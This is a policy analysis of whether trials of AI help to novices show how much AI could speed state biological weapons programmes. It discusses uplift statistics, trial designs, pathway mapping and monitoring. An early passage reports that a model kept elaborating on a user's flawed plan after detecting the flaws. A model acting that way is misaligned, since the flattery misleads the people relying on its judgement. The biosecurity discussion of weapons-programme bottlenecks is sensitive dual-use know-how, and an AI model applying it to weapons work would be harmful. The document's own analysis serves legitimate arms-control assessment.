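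Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold mainly because its original ideas were weak and its judgement was poor. It tended to build on whatever plan a user proposed, even after detecting flaws in it, and missed how errors would accumulate over a long project. A well-run team with experienced leaders could compensate for some of this, but in a programme where nobody dares to question a director's favourite idea, a model that elaborates on it could make things worse.

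Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Biologists who had tested both models rated it no more helpful than Mythos 5, with a median rating of 2 out of 4. In chemistry, two experts gave it a 3 and another gave it a 0, which shows how much such ratings depend on who asks the questions and what they want to know.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced new protections for Mythos 5 without deciding that it had crossed CB-2. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on whether AI reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would suit assessments of states better than a single test of whether AI can replace a top specialist, since a state may have plenty of experts in one field and none in another.

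Another of Anthropic's thresholds fits a state programme better than CB-1 or CB-2 does. A model crosses it if it can dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 does not cross it. The evidence came from Anthropic's own AI research, where the model could not replace the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is weak evidence of how much the model would help a biological programme, whose scientists may have different bottlenecks.

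Safeguards may also restrict novices more than states. Anthropic filters dangerous biological requests in Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and reserves the fuller biological capabilities for vetted users. But it accepts that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered version, for example by stealing it. Anthropic did not think states were currently making this a priority. A filter that stops most novices could therefore widen the gap between them and a capable government, whatever their skill, because the government could still get access.

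### Design tools in expert hands

Trained people may have a larger advantage with biological design tools than with chatbots, because the design tools are harder to use. King and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that AI models had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked in the laboratory. This result is evidence of what an expert team can do with design tools and good facilities, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with them or that a similar approach would produce a weapon.

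The advantage may shrink as general-purpose models learn to do design work themselves. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave models a sequence-design problem that Dyno had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market. Mythos 5 did about as well as the best of them. The problem came with clean data and a clear score, which a weapons programme would often have to produce for itself. Still, a small team might need fewer computational biologists if a model can do this part of their job.

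*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes design tools as parts of increasingly automated research. Automation could help a novice who cannot operate the tools, but a state that can pay for an automated laboratory may still benefit more. The trials of trained scientists described above did not test either possibility.

### The missing laboratory trial

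A mid-2026 literature review looked for laboratory trials of whether AI helps experts or people with some experience, and found none. Anthropic's later exercises were also desk studies. The closest evidence is OpenAI's December 2025 report that a model could speed up laboratory work by suggesting changes to existing procedures. OpenAI tested the model's suggestions but did not compare scientists who had AI with similar scientists who didn't.

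The view's main premise is that trained people can turn advice into physical results. In the novice trials, AI made a large difference to on-screen tasks and at most a modest one to laboratory work. Trained scientists might have the skill to turn more of AI's help into laboratory results, or AI might add little to what they already know. Desk studies cannot show which is true, because they do not test laboratory work.

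Most of the evidence also comes from companies testing their own products. Anthropic chose the tasks, wrote the thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them, although outside experts graded much of the work. It has mixed incentives, because a high rating can delay a release but also advertise a powerful model. It also uses a different baseline from other researchers. For Mythos Preview, it set out to measure uplift against the tools available in 2023, so part of any gain it reports could come from capabilities that older or rival models already had.

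Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, think the field has concentrated too much on the lone terrorist. In a passage quoted in Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they warn that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Trials with scientists working alone would only partly correct this. A scientist in a state programme has to use colleagues' results and hand over work that colleagues can repeat. AI could make an individual faster without making either task easier.

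## Whether a result on novices can be carried over to a state programme

Novices gained little from AI in the laboratory trial and a great deal in the desk study, so each side of the debate over whether AI will help weapons programmes has a study to cite. Both sides are applying a result about untrained individuals to a government. Doctors face a similar problem when deciding whether a drug trial applies to patients unlike those who took part, and statisticians have worked out when such a result can be carried over.

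### When a trial result carries over

A trial measures the average effect on its participants. Another group will have the same average only if the effect does not depend on anything that differs between the groups. If it does, researchers can sometimes correct for the difference. Suppose 80 of a trial's 100 participants have no science degree and gain 5 points from AI, while the 20 with a science degree gain 15. The average gain is 7 points. In a population where half the people have a science degree, it would be 10. Researchers could calculate this from the trial data by giving more weight to the participants with a science degree.

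Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, set out what is required to correct a trial's result for a different population. People outside the trial must respond in the same way as participants who share their relevant characteristics. Dahabreh and colleagues call this a "strong and untestable assumption", and the trial can't confirm it because it has no results from people who didn't take part. Every relevant kind of person in the new population must also have had some chance of being in the trial.

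Trials with novices deliberately break that last condition. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, so no reweighting of its participants can represent a professional virologist. It also recruited around Boston, but where someone lives probably makes no difference to how well they grow cells, whereas laboratory experience almost certainly does. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) describes a similar requirement that, for anything that changes the effect, the new population's values must fall within the range found in the trial. Everyone in the Active Site trial worked alone, so it provides no data on teams.

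Experience might raise people's chance of success without changing how much AI adds to it. In that case, the trial's estimate of the gain would hold for scientists even though its success rates would not. But whether the gain is the same depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) points out that a characteristic can change an effect expressed as a ratio and leave the difference unchanged. For example, an extra 10 percentage points would double a 10% success rate but raise a 60% rate by only a sixth.

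*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI system. Researchers interested in capable attackers cannot recruit them, so they use students or professionals instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), warn that failing to explain this substitution can lead to "overconfident extrapolation".

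### How a state programme differs from the trial

| | Active Site's participants | A state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little or no laboratory experience | Can include trained scientists and specialists |
| Team size | One person | From a handful of people to thousands |
| Time | Up to 39 sessions of four hours | Years |
| Money | No budget to manage | A government's budget |
| Equipment | A working laboratory, supplied free | Whatever the state can buy or build |
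| Secrecy | None | Limits on recruiting, buying and sharing results |
| Access to models | Leading commercial models, without safety filters | Commercial, open-weight or home-grown models |

Most of these differences favour the state, but that does not necessarily mean it would gain more from AI. More time probably does increase the gain, since staff can practise using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it.

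A secret programme could have worse equipment than the trial's participants, who were given a working laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that export controls force covert programmes to buy from many suppliers. The parts may not fit together or suit the work, and making them fit takes further research. AI might help with that problem, but the trial's participants never faced it. A rich state, by contrast, could buy automation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an AI-controlled robot that grew cells about as well as people did by hand. A laboratory with such machines would depend less on the manual skill that novices lack.

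Active Site checked whether AI's effect varied among its participants, but only on the task of growing cells. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on earlier experience of biology, earlier use of language models or scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning. This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference, because 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biological experience. The check therefore mostly compared beginners who differed little in experience.

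### If novices gain nothing

A delegate who concludes that AI will not help a state because it did not help novices in the laboratory is making two assumptions. The first is that the true effect on novices is close to zero. The second is that whatever prevented novices from benefiting would also prevent a state's staff from benefiting.

The Active Site trial does not establish the first assumption, because its results are compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances. There are also good reasons to doubt the second. Most of the failures on the DNA task began with a bad plan, and the models supplied some of the bad advice. A trained biologist would be more likely to notice bad advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests this as a possible reason why its results differ from demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. In Anthropic's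 desk trial, biologists with doctorates scored much higher with AI than without it, which also counts against the inference.

The tasks may differ as well as the people, since a state might want AI for something that no novice would attempt. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the American research institute CNAS, considered whether AI could help advanced actors make weapons with more precise effects, which would give states more reason to use them. For non-state actors, it was more concerned about help with acquiring agents and correcting failed experiments. The report called the possibility of more precise weapons speculative, and trials with novices still cannot confirm or exclude it.

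None of this proves that states will benefit from AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also expects AI to do little for weapons programmes, but she bases that on how past programmes failed, so her conclusion could be right even though the inference from novices is unsound.

### If novices gain a lot

The opposite inference, that a large gain for novices implies a large gain for a state, holds only if the state lacks the same things as the novices and their absence is what delays its programme. Advice on which materials to use may greatly help a beginner who can't choose the right ones, but it would add nothing for an institute whose staff chose them correctly years ago.

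Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) use a similar point in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to justify leaving skilled people out of uplift studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They argue that people with medium or high skill already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with the help AI provides and inflate the measured effect. Many of these researchers work at Amazon, which develops its own models.

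That concern applies to a study without a control group. In a randomised trial, skilled people in the control group would have the same existing ability, so comparing the groups would remove its effect. Gupta and colleagues' better reason is that most companies' safety frameworks are meant to identify whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts are not in that group. A company deciding whether to release a model may reasonably concentrate on that question. The Convention's parties also need to know whether an already capable government would finish sooner, and they will not learn this from studies designed around newly capable people.

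The choice has left little evidence about experts. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies in a table, but it clearly describes only two as controlled comparisons involving experts. One is OpenAI's GPT-4 study. The other, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and an early version of Claude, found no significant uplift. Both models are far less capable than today's. Anthropic's 2026 trials with biologists are more informative, but they were desk studies.

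Existing results do not directly support inferring from large gains among novices that a state programme would also gain greatly. The clearest large gain among novices came from a desk study, and novices using models of the same generation gained much less in the laboratory. If a large gain does not reliably carry over from desk to laboratory even among novices, there is little basis for assuming that it carries over to a state programme.

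### Whether uplift shrinks or grows with skill

Novice trials would be more useful if it were known how uplift changes with skill. If uplift always shrank as skill rose, a novice result would be an upper limit on what trained scientists gain from AI on the same task, and if it always grew, the result would be a lower limit. Either relationship would have to hold well beyond the range of skill the trials covered.

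The argument that uplift shrinks as skill grows depends on the assumption that AI mainly supplies knowledge and that skilled people already have most of it. Some of the specialists who tried Mythos Preview for Anthropic said that it helped them most in subjects they knew least. But experts may still have plenty to learn. According to Chan and colleagues, models outscored virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own areas. The test did not measure whether the virologists would do better with a model's help.

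The argument that uplift grows with expertise assumes that the benefit depends on asking good questions, rejecting bad answers and acting on the rest. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more than students, but the difference could easily have been chance. Anthropic's later finding that knowledgeable users caught more errors also fits the argument, but it does not show that they gained more overall, because catching an error may only prevent the model's advice from making their work worse.

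*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* does not show whether its result on novices carries over to a state programme. Its experts worked without AI, so nobody can calculate from the study how much AI would have helped them.

Both accounts may be partly right. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They expect specialists to gain speed and breadth but little new basic ability. Uplift might therefore rise with skill up to a point and then fall. A trial of only novices or only specialists would miss the people in between, who could be the ordinary microbiologists a government can most easily recruit.

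The disagreement is also partly about how to measure uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. They think even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. This is their judgement, not a measured result, and they recommend reporting uplift separately for each group of users. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how uplift depends on the user.

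Even a clear finding on how skill affects uplift would apply only to individuals. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that anyone concerned about institutions also needs to understand uplift in groups. Scientists tested individually could gain less than novices, yet a team of the same scientists could gain more because its members divide the work and correct one another.

### Why a higher score is not a time saving

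Even if trained scientists gained exactly as much from AI as novices did, a government's rivals would still want to know how many years AI would save, and most trials don't measure that. For example, the odds ratio of 4.16 in the novice desk study describes correct answers, so it does not mean that anyone worked four times as fast.

A higher success rate can save time if people repeat an experiment until it works. If each attempt takes a month and has the same chance of success, the average time to success is one month divided by that chance. In the invented cases below, AI multiplies the odds of success by four.

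| Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 20 months | 5.8 months | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 80% | 2 months | 1.3 months | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 97% | 1.1 months | 1.0 months | 1.1 times |

AI assistance with the same odds ratio saves a struggling team more than a year and a skilled team a few days. Someone who applied the novices' odds ratio of four to a state programme, and read it as a fourfold speed-up, could be far off even if the odds ratio was correct.

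Active Site did record time, but the researchers found only one significant difference, the AI group's six-day lead in growing cells. The method counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period, so part of that lead comes from more people succeeding rather than from faster work. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so the researchers treat the times as a rough sign of efficiency, not as the speed of a particular task.

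A reliable speed for one task would still have to be set against the rest of the programme. If the stages follow one another, the total time is the sum of each stage's duration divided by its speed-up:

Total time = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ

Here d is how long a stage takes without AI, and s is how many times faster AI makes it. In a hypothetical ten-year programme, the first stage lasts one year.

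| Effect of AI | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| First stage twice as fast | 1/2 + 9 | 9.5 years |
| First stage ten times as fast | 1/10 + 9 | 9.1 years |
| Every stage 1.5 times as fast | 10/1.5 | 6.7 years |

In a ten-year programme whose first stage takes one year, a tenfold speed-up of that stage saves less than a year, while a much smaller speed-up of every stage saves more than three. The tasks in the novice trials belong mostly to the early, research part of a programme. If the Active Site estimate for a typical task (1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62) were a speed-up and applied to the whole first stage, the programme would take 9.7 years, with an interval from 9.4 to 10.4. If AI also made the remaining nine years 10% faster, that would save another 0.8 years, which is more than the first stage would save even with a speed-up of 2.62. No trial has measured the speed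 of those later stages.

The formula leaves out some things that happen in real programmes. When stages overlap, speeding up one may save no time overall if another still takes as long. AI could also remove a whole round of failed tests, which would shorten a stage by more than faster work alone. Or it could slow later work. If AI halved the first stage but led the team to a design that took 10% longer to develop and produce, the programme would last 10.4 years, longer than without AI.

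### A government that starts with few specialists

Novice results are most relevant to a government that is only starting a programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that most covert programmes start with little or no relevant expertise. If such a government recruited 20 science graduates with theoretical knowledge but hardly any laboratory practice, they would resemble many of the participants in Active Site's trial. For their first few months, the trial would be reasonable evidence of how much AI could help each of them with basic techniques, and it suggests that the help would be modest.

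The resemblance would not last, because the government could train them. Growing cells and assembling DNA are ordinary skills that a recruit could learn openly on a university course in medical research. The government could also hire people who already have these skills. By replacing training or hiring, AI could therefore save at most the time they would have taken, and less if other parts of the programme could go ahead in the meantime.

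Training and hiring work less well for rare skills. A government may have nobody who can teach them, and recruiting a foreign specialist could expose the programme. If AI could replace a specialist whom the government could neither hire nor train, it might remove a barrier that would otherwise last many years. Novice trials provide little evidence about this because they test basic skills. Anthropic's exercise comparing general microbiologists with plant-disease specialists is more relevant, though it involved only a few pairs and no laboratory work.

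A new programme also differs from a collection of beginners because its recruits would work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that how quickly they learn depends on their initial expertise and on whether their managers let them learn from one another. Secrecy tends to prevent this exchange. AI might partly compensate by answering questions that a recruit is not allowed to ask a colleague in another team, but it could not supply that colleague's discoveries unless someone had given it the results, which the same secrecy rules might forbid.

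### Models without commercial safeguards

AI companies' safeguards can stop a member of the public from getting dangerous advice, but a state has more ways to avoid depending on those companies. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers, or have a domestic institute or company build one. The state would then decide which questions the model answers.

Active Site's participants used models without safety filters, so in this respect they were more like a government's staff than ordinary customers. The models in RAND's 2024 study often refused requests, so that study is a poorer guide to what a state could get from a model it controls.

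A state that avoids commercial models is at a disadvantage if the models it can run privately are less capable than the best commercial ones. For a long programme, though, a delay in getting a capable model may matter little. If open-weight models were a year behind, a government starting a ten-year programme would wait one year for the abilities of today's leading commercial model and have nine years left to use them. A lone attacker who wanted to act within months could not wait that long. Open-weight models already do well on at least one measure, Reflection AI's test of practical laboratory knowledge.

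Many biological design tools are also open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of 57 leading tools it examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. For these tools, a state may not have to accept an inferior version.

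Commercial safeguards could still slow a government that wanted the best general-purpose model and could not build or steal one. They might matter most to a small state with little computing equipment of its own. But running an AI model is ordinary civilian work, so a government can openly advertise for software engineers without arousing the suspicion that recruiting weapons specialists would.

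## What evidence a state-focused assessment would need

A trial of novices cannot measure a state programme, however it is adjusted. A state-focused assessment, meaning one of how AI changes the speed, cost, size or visibility of such a programme, needs its own evidence. The assessors must first decide what to measure.

### Five outcomes

Programme time runs from a government's decision to start until it has a weapon that serves the government's purpose. The definition has to include the purpose because a security service that wants a small quantity for assassinations can finish long before an army that wants a stockpile.

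An assessment would need to count a programme's total staff and its scarce specialists separately, because AI could move the two numbers in different directions. A programme might manage without an expert whom nobody else in the country could replace, yet hire more people overall to run the models and check their output. Cost matters most for poorer governments, because a saving that a rich state would hardly notice could make a programme affordable for them.

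An assessment should measure the chance of failure by a set deadline, because a programme with nothing to show after ten years may still be running. Suppose that, without AI, 20 of every 100 similar programmes would have a working weapon after five years and 40 after ten. If AI raised those numbers to 35 and 42, it would mostly be speeding up programmes that would have succeeded within ten years anyway. If the numbers with AI were instead 20 and 60, it would be helping programmes that would otherwise have missed the ten-year deadline. The average time taken by successful programmes could then rise, because these additional successes come late. An assessor who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that AI had slowed states down.

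Visibility is the chance that outsiders notice a programme before it finishes, and it depends partly on how long the programme lasts. If other governments have a 10% chance of discovering a programme in any given year, they have a 47% chance of discovering one that lasts six years and a 27% chance of discovering one that lasts three. Halving the yearly chance to 5% lowers the chance for a six-year programme almost equally, to 26%. If AI halved both the programme's length and the yearly chance of discovery, the overall chance would fall to 14%.

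For each outcome, the assessment should compare a state using AI with the same state working today without it. The state without AI would still have search engines, ordinary scientific software and money to hire consultants. Comparing an AI-assisted programme with one from the 1970s would credit AI with 50 years of other progress.

### Past programmes as a baseline

To estimate how much time AI saves, an assessor needs to know how long the work takes without it. Past programmes are the only direct evidence of how long a whole weapons effort takes. The histories by Cross and Carus and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are a start, but they would be more useful if historians compiled them into a common dataset. For each programme, it could include when each stage began and ended, how many people worked on it, and what caused each delay, whether missing information, unskilled staff, unsuitable equipment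 or political interference. An assessor could then shorten only the delays that AI might have affected when estimating the time saved.

Too few state programmes are known to estimate their success rate precisely. Suppose historians agreed that five of 24 known programmes had produced an effective weapon. The success rate would be 21%, but the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 7% to 42%, even if the 24 were a random sample of all programmes. Known programmes are not a random sample, because well-hidden successes are the kind of case most likely to be missing. Bajema and Zarka (2025) had a similar problem in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They found few historical cases or robust datasets that involved both AI and such weapons, so they relied on experts instead.

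Scientists can now buy services and equipment that Soviet institutes had to develop themselves, so some stages would be shorter today even without AI. Civilian industry could provide more recent figures for some of these stages, such as how long a company usually takes to start making an established product at a new plant. Estimates of organisational delays are harder to update because companies don't operate under the secrecy of an illegal programme.

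### A trial with teams of scientists

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health could learn what AI does for scientists by working with those who use it. Measuring uplift would also require a controlled trial, and nobody has published one with teams doing this kind of work.

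In one possible study, a laboratory develops a harmless civilian process, such as making an industrial enzyme to a fixed standard. Its staff write the fullest instructions they can and send them, with samples, to teams at other sites with different equipment. Each team has two experienced biologists, an engineer and a technician. The researchers randomly assign the teams to three groups.

| Group | Instructions, samples and internet | AI models | Visit from the original laboratory |
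|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Yes | No | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visitor | Yes | No | One scientist for a month |

Comparing the AI group with the documents-only group would measure uplift. Comparing it with the visitor group would test whether AI can replace the colleagues that staff at Stepnogorsk needed to have with them in person.

The trial would run for six months and could cover all five outcomes. Researchers would record the days until a team made three acceptable batches in a row, the hours worked, the requests for outside specialists, the money spent and the share of teams that never succeeded. They could also count the purchases and outside enquiries that an observer might notice.

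The difficulty is the number of teams. Members of a team succeed or fail together, so four people in one team provide one result, not four. For a comparison of two groups, the approximate number of teams needed in each is:

n = 15.7 × σ² / (ln r)²

Here r is the speed-up the researchers want to detect, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of teams' times, which measures how much teams vary. The constant 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes a σ of 0.5, which means a fairly slow team takes about 1.6 times as long as a typical one.

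| True speed-up from AI | Teams per group | People in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 | 72 |
| 1.5 times | 24 | 192 |
| 1.2 times | 118 | 944 |

To detect a 1.5-fold speed-up, the three groups would need 72 teams, or 288 people for half a year. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, staff would cost about $22 million, excluding equipment. A 1.2-fold speed-up could still save a state more than a year over a long programme, but a trial able to detect it would be nearly five times as large.

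Researchers could save money by having each team work on two processes, one with AI and one without, in random order. If half the variation in times comes from lasting differences between teams, 12 teams would be enough to detect a 1.5-fold speed-up, instead of the 48 needed if they were split into two groups. But a team that used AI first would bring what it had learned to the second process, which would make AI look less helpful, and the trial would take twice as long.

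A claim that AI is as good as a visitor needs more evidence than a claim that it helps. If the AI and visitor groups had 24 teams each and took the same average time, the 95% interval would still include the possibility that either group was about a third slower than the other. The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. They should also use several visitors, because otherwise the result might depend on one unusually good or bad teacher.

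Even a well-run trial would cover only part of what a state programme does. Researchers could imitate secrecy by splitting each team between two rooms and allowing only approved documents to pass between them, but they could not ethically make participants afraid to contradict their director. Participants would also be working on a process already known to work, so the trial would leave out most of the research stage. Newer models would be available by the time the results were ready, as happened with the novice trial.

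Company records could fill some of these gaps. Firms regularly move processes between plants, and comparing moves made before and after they adopted AI would cover many more projects for much less money. But the comparison would be less reliable, because firms that adopt AI early may be better managed, and their other methods also improve over time.

### Mapping whole pathways

A team trial measures one or two stages, so an assessor still has to work out what the result means for a complete programme. The formula for adding up stage times assumes a single sequence of stages, but a government may have several routes to the same weapon.

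The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, deals with this problem through acquisition path analysis. Its analysts use what they know about a country's nuclear plants, materials and research to map every technically plausible route the country could take to obtain material usable in a nuclear weapon. A route may involve diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, building a secret one or importing what is missing. The analysts judge whether the country could carry out each step and how long it would take. Inspectors use the results to decide where to look and how often, since a route that takes months needs more frequent checks than one that takes years. The agency does not judge whether the country intends to follow any of the routes.

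VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, and King's College London applied this logic to hypothetical biological weapons programmes. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the work, which was part of discussions it helped hold in August. The researchers mapped pathways from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon, and listed the "observables" at each point, meaning signs that an outsider could in principle detect. They then assessed which monitoring measures would detect those signs. They found practical gaps in the Convention's existing confidence-building measures that varied from case to case. The exercise also shows how much detail governments would need to weigh the confidence a measure gives against its cost and intrusiveness.

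UNIDIR does not describe the exercise as a study of AI, but analysts could adapt it by estimating each step twice, once with AI and once without. Suppose a government has two routes, and AI shortens the first from six years to 5.5 and the second from eight years to five. The three-year saving on the second route shortens the fastest possible programme by only one year. But the second route is now the faster one, so governments that concentrate their monitoring on the first would be watching for the wrong signs.

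The nuclear method is hard to apply to biological weapons. Every nuclear route requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and few plants in the world can make. Biological agents multiply, so a small sample can become a large stock, and much of the equipment for growing them is also used in vaccine plants and breweries. Biological weapons can be reached by more routes, and the steps are less distinctive. Analysts can also miss a route, particularly if AI makes possible something that no past programme tried. Adding up guessed times for each step gives a total that looks more exact than it is, so each estimate should be given as a range, with its source.

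### Rating biological design tools

Ratings of individual AI tools could supply some of the information a pathway map needs, an idea that predates today's models. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies in 2016 to study the risks of synthetic biology. The Academies produced a framework with four factors, including how usable a technology is. Analysts can use the framework to find an actor's bottlenecks and to notice when a new technique removes one.

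RAND's Risk Index Observatory applies a similar idea to AI. According to UNIDIR, it grades biological tools, such as protein-design programs, by risk, to identify dangerous capabilities early without blanket restrictions on responsible research. Sundaram describes related work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on a register for monitoring these tools. In the United States, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate leading design tools, including non-commercial ones. Including non-commercial tools matters because many design tools come from universities, which do not publish the safety reports that large AI companies do.

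A tool's effect on a state programme depends on who uses it, so a single grade for the tool is not enough. The same design software might be useless to an institute with no computational biologists but save another several months. Raters could grade each tool separately for users with different staff and facilities, and state which stage of a programme it affects. Otherwise, a diplomat may read a high grade as a forecast that states will get weapons sooner, when the tool might only speed up design work that was not causing delays.

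Grades also go out of date. Sundaram reports that in March 2025 the National Academies judged that AI tools could help design toxins and other molecules but could not modify or create pathogens, and knew of no datasets that could train a model to do so. King and colleagues have since reported working AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, so the result does not refute the Academies' judgement about human pathogens, but it would be a reason to review it. Tools that a government builds in secret will never appear in a public index. A detailed public ranking of the most dangerous tools could also help people who want to misuse them choose among them, so some of the reasoning behind the grades may have to stay confidential.

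### National capacity

An assessment would also need to establish what a particular state could do with these tools. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US intelligence community, describes access to models, training data and computing as "serious chokepoints" for advanced AI tools. Users also need the technical knowledge to apply them. An assessment could therefore compare states by their computing power, biological data, automated laboratories and the quality of the models they build at home.

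Data may be the hardest of these to judge from outside. Bajema and Zarka's study starts from the observation that an AI model can help directly only with work that someone has turned into data relevant to the problem. AI can also improve manual work that machines have taken over, or help a programme indirectly by improving technologies that link the digital and physical worlds, such as 3D printing or gene synthesis. Assessors could therefore ask whether anyone in a given country has recorded or automated the work at each stage. Where no one has, a better model may change little.

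Outsiders can test a country's open-weight models to learn something about its technical level. They cannot test classified models, though a government's published models may show roughly how good the classified ones could be. Computing power is a poor guide because a state can rent it abroad, and a state that owns a great deal may use none of it for biology.

Counting equipment also does not measure what Sundaram calls absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to take up a new method and make it work. An assessor could estimate this from a country's civilian record, such as how many years its public laboratories took to adopt an earlier technique after it became available. Two countries with the same machines might differ by several years in how long they take.

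Existing national scores mostly measure things other than a state's ability to make biological weapons. The World Health Organization, for example, has a tool that governments can use to assess gaps in how they manage biological risks, and it produces a risk score. A good score would show that a state has sound rules for its laboratories, but not how quickly those laboratories could make a weapon. The International Science Council's *Compliance and verification BWC* (2025) comes nearer to a state-focused assessment. It proposes agreed indicators of biological threats, a set of scientifically feasible scenarios and a graded scale of compliance that allows for differences in states' capabilities. Those scenarios could include AI, provided the scale kept capability separate from compliance, since having excellent biologists and fast computers does not breach the Convention.

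### Intent and outward signs

A state capable of making a biological weapon won't produce one unless it intends to, and Bajema and Zarka treat intent as the decisive factor. Evidence of intent is also the weakest. Bijl and colleagues say the Convention's critical weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove, which results in a lack of verification. Intelligence agencies can look for orders, secret budgets, military doctrine or staff willing to talk, but they can also be badly wrong. In 2002 the American and British governments said that Iraq had biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion.

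An assessment could ask more narrowly whether AI changes what officials want. Interviews with people who once advised governments on biological weapons programmes would help, as would exercises in which former officials choose between policies after hearing different estimates of a programme's length and risk. If participants told that a programme would take three years chose it no more often than those told eight, that would support the view that feasibility matters little. The evidence would still be weak, because participants face neither a real enemy nor the consequences of being caught. Such exercises would also miss a possibility that Sundaram raises. People already use AI to shape public opinion, and they might use it to make biological weapons seem useful or necessary, which could erode the norm against them without making them any easier to build.

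The effect on visibility is easier to study. Researchers could create files on 40 fictional institutes, containing job advertisements, purchases, publications and annual reports to the Convention. Twenty institutes would be peaceful and twenty would each conceal a weapons programme. Ten of the programmes would have fewer staff and purchases because they used AI. Analysts would try to find the programmes without knowing which institutes had them. If they found eight of the ten programmes that did not use AI but only four of the ten that did, AI would have halved the detection rate under the assumptions built into the files.

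False accusations would matter just as much, because real programmes are rare. Suppose two of 1,000 institutes hide a programme, and analysts identify 80% of hidden programmes but wrongly accuse 5% of peaceful institutes. They would accuse about 50 innocent institutes and one or two guilty ones. This ratio could get worse if AI became common in ordinary laboratories, because signs that once looked suspicious, such as a small team with an unusually large output, would become normal.

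This design's weakness is that the files contain only signs their writers thought of. Using AI may also create new signs, including records of questions put to a commercial model and purchases of specialised computers. AI can help observers too. In what UNIDIR describes as early-stage research, the VERIBIO project at two Hamburg universities is developing an AI model to detect when the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process is not the expected one, which could mean that someone has replaced it with a strain that makes something harmful. An assessment of visibility should therefore estimate AI's net effect when both the programme and its observers can use it.

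A programme's visibility also affects how long it takes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the prospect of an inspection or a police raid could make people halt work, move equipment and perhaps destroy documents and stocks. If AI made a programme less likely to attract attention, it could save time by preventing these interruptions, even if it gave the scientists no technical help.

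### Expert judgement about different actors

Most of the evidence described so far does not yet exist, so published assessments of states rely on expert judgement. LaLonde and colleagues organised theirs around seven short fictional cases, sorted by actor. Three concern people outside government (an amateur, a disgruntled graduate student, and terrorists or other violent groups), and four concern nation states.

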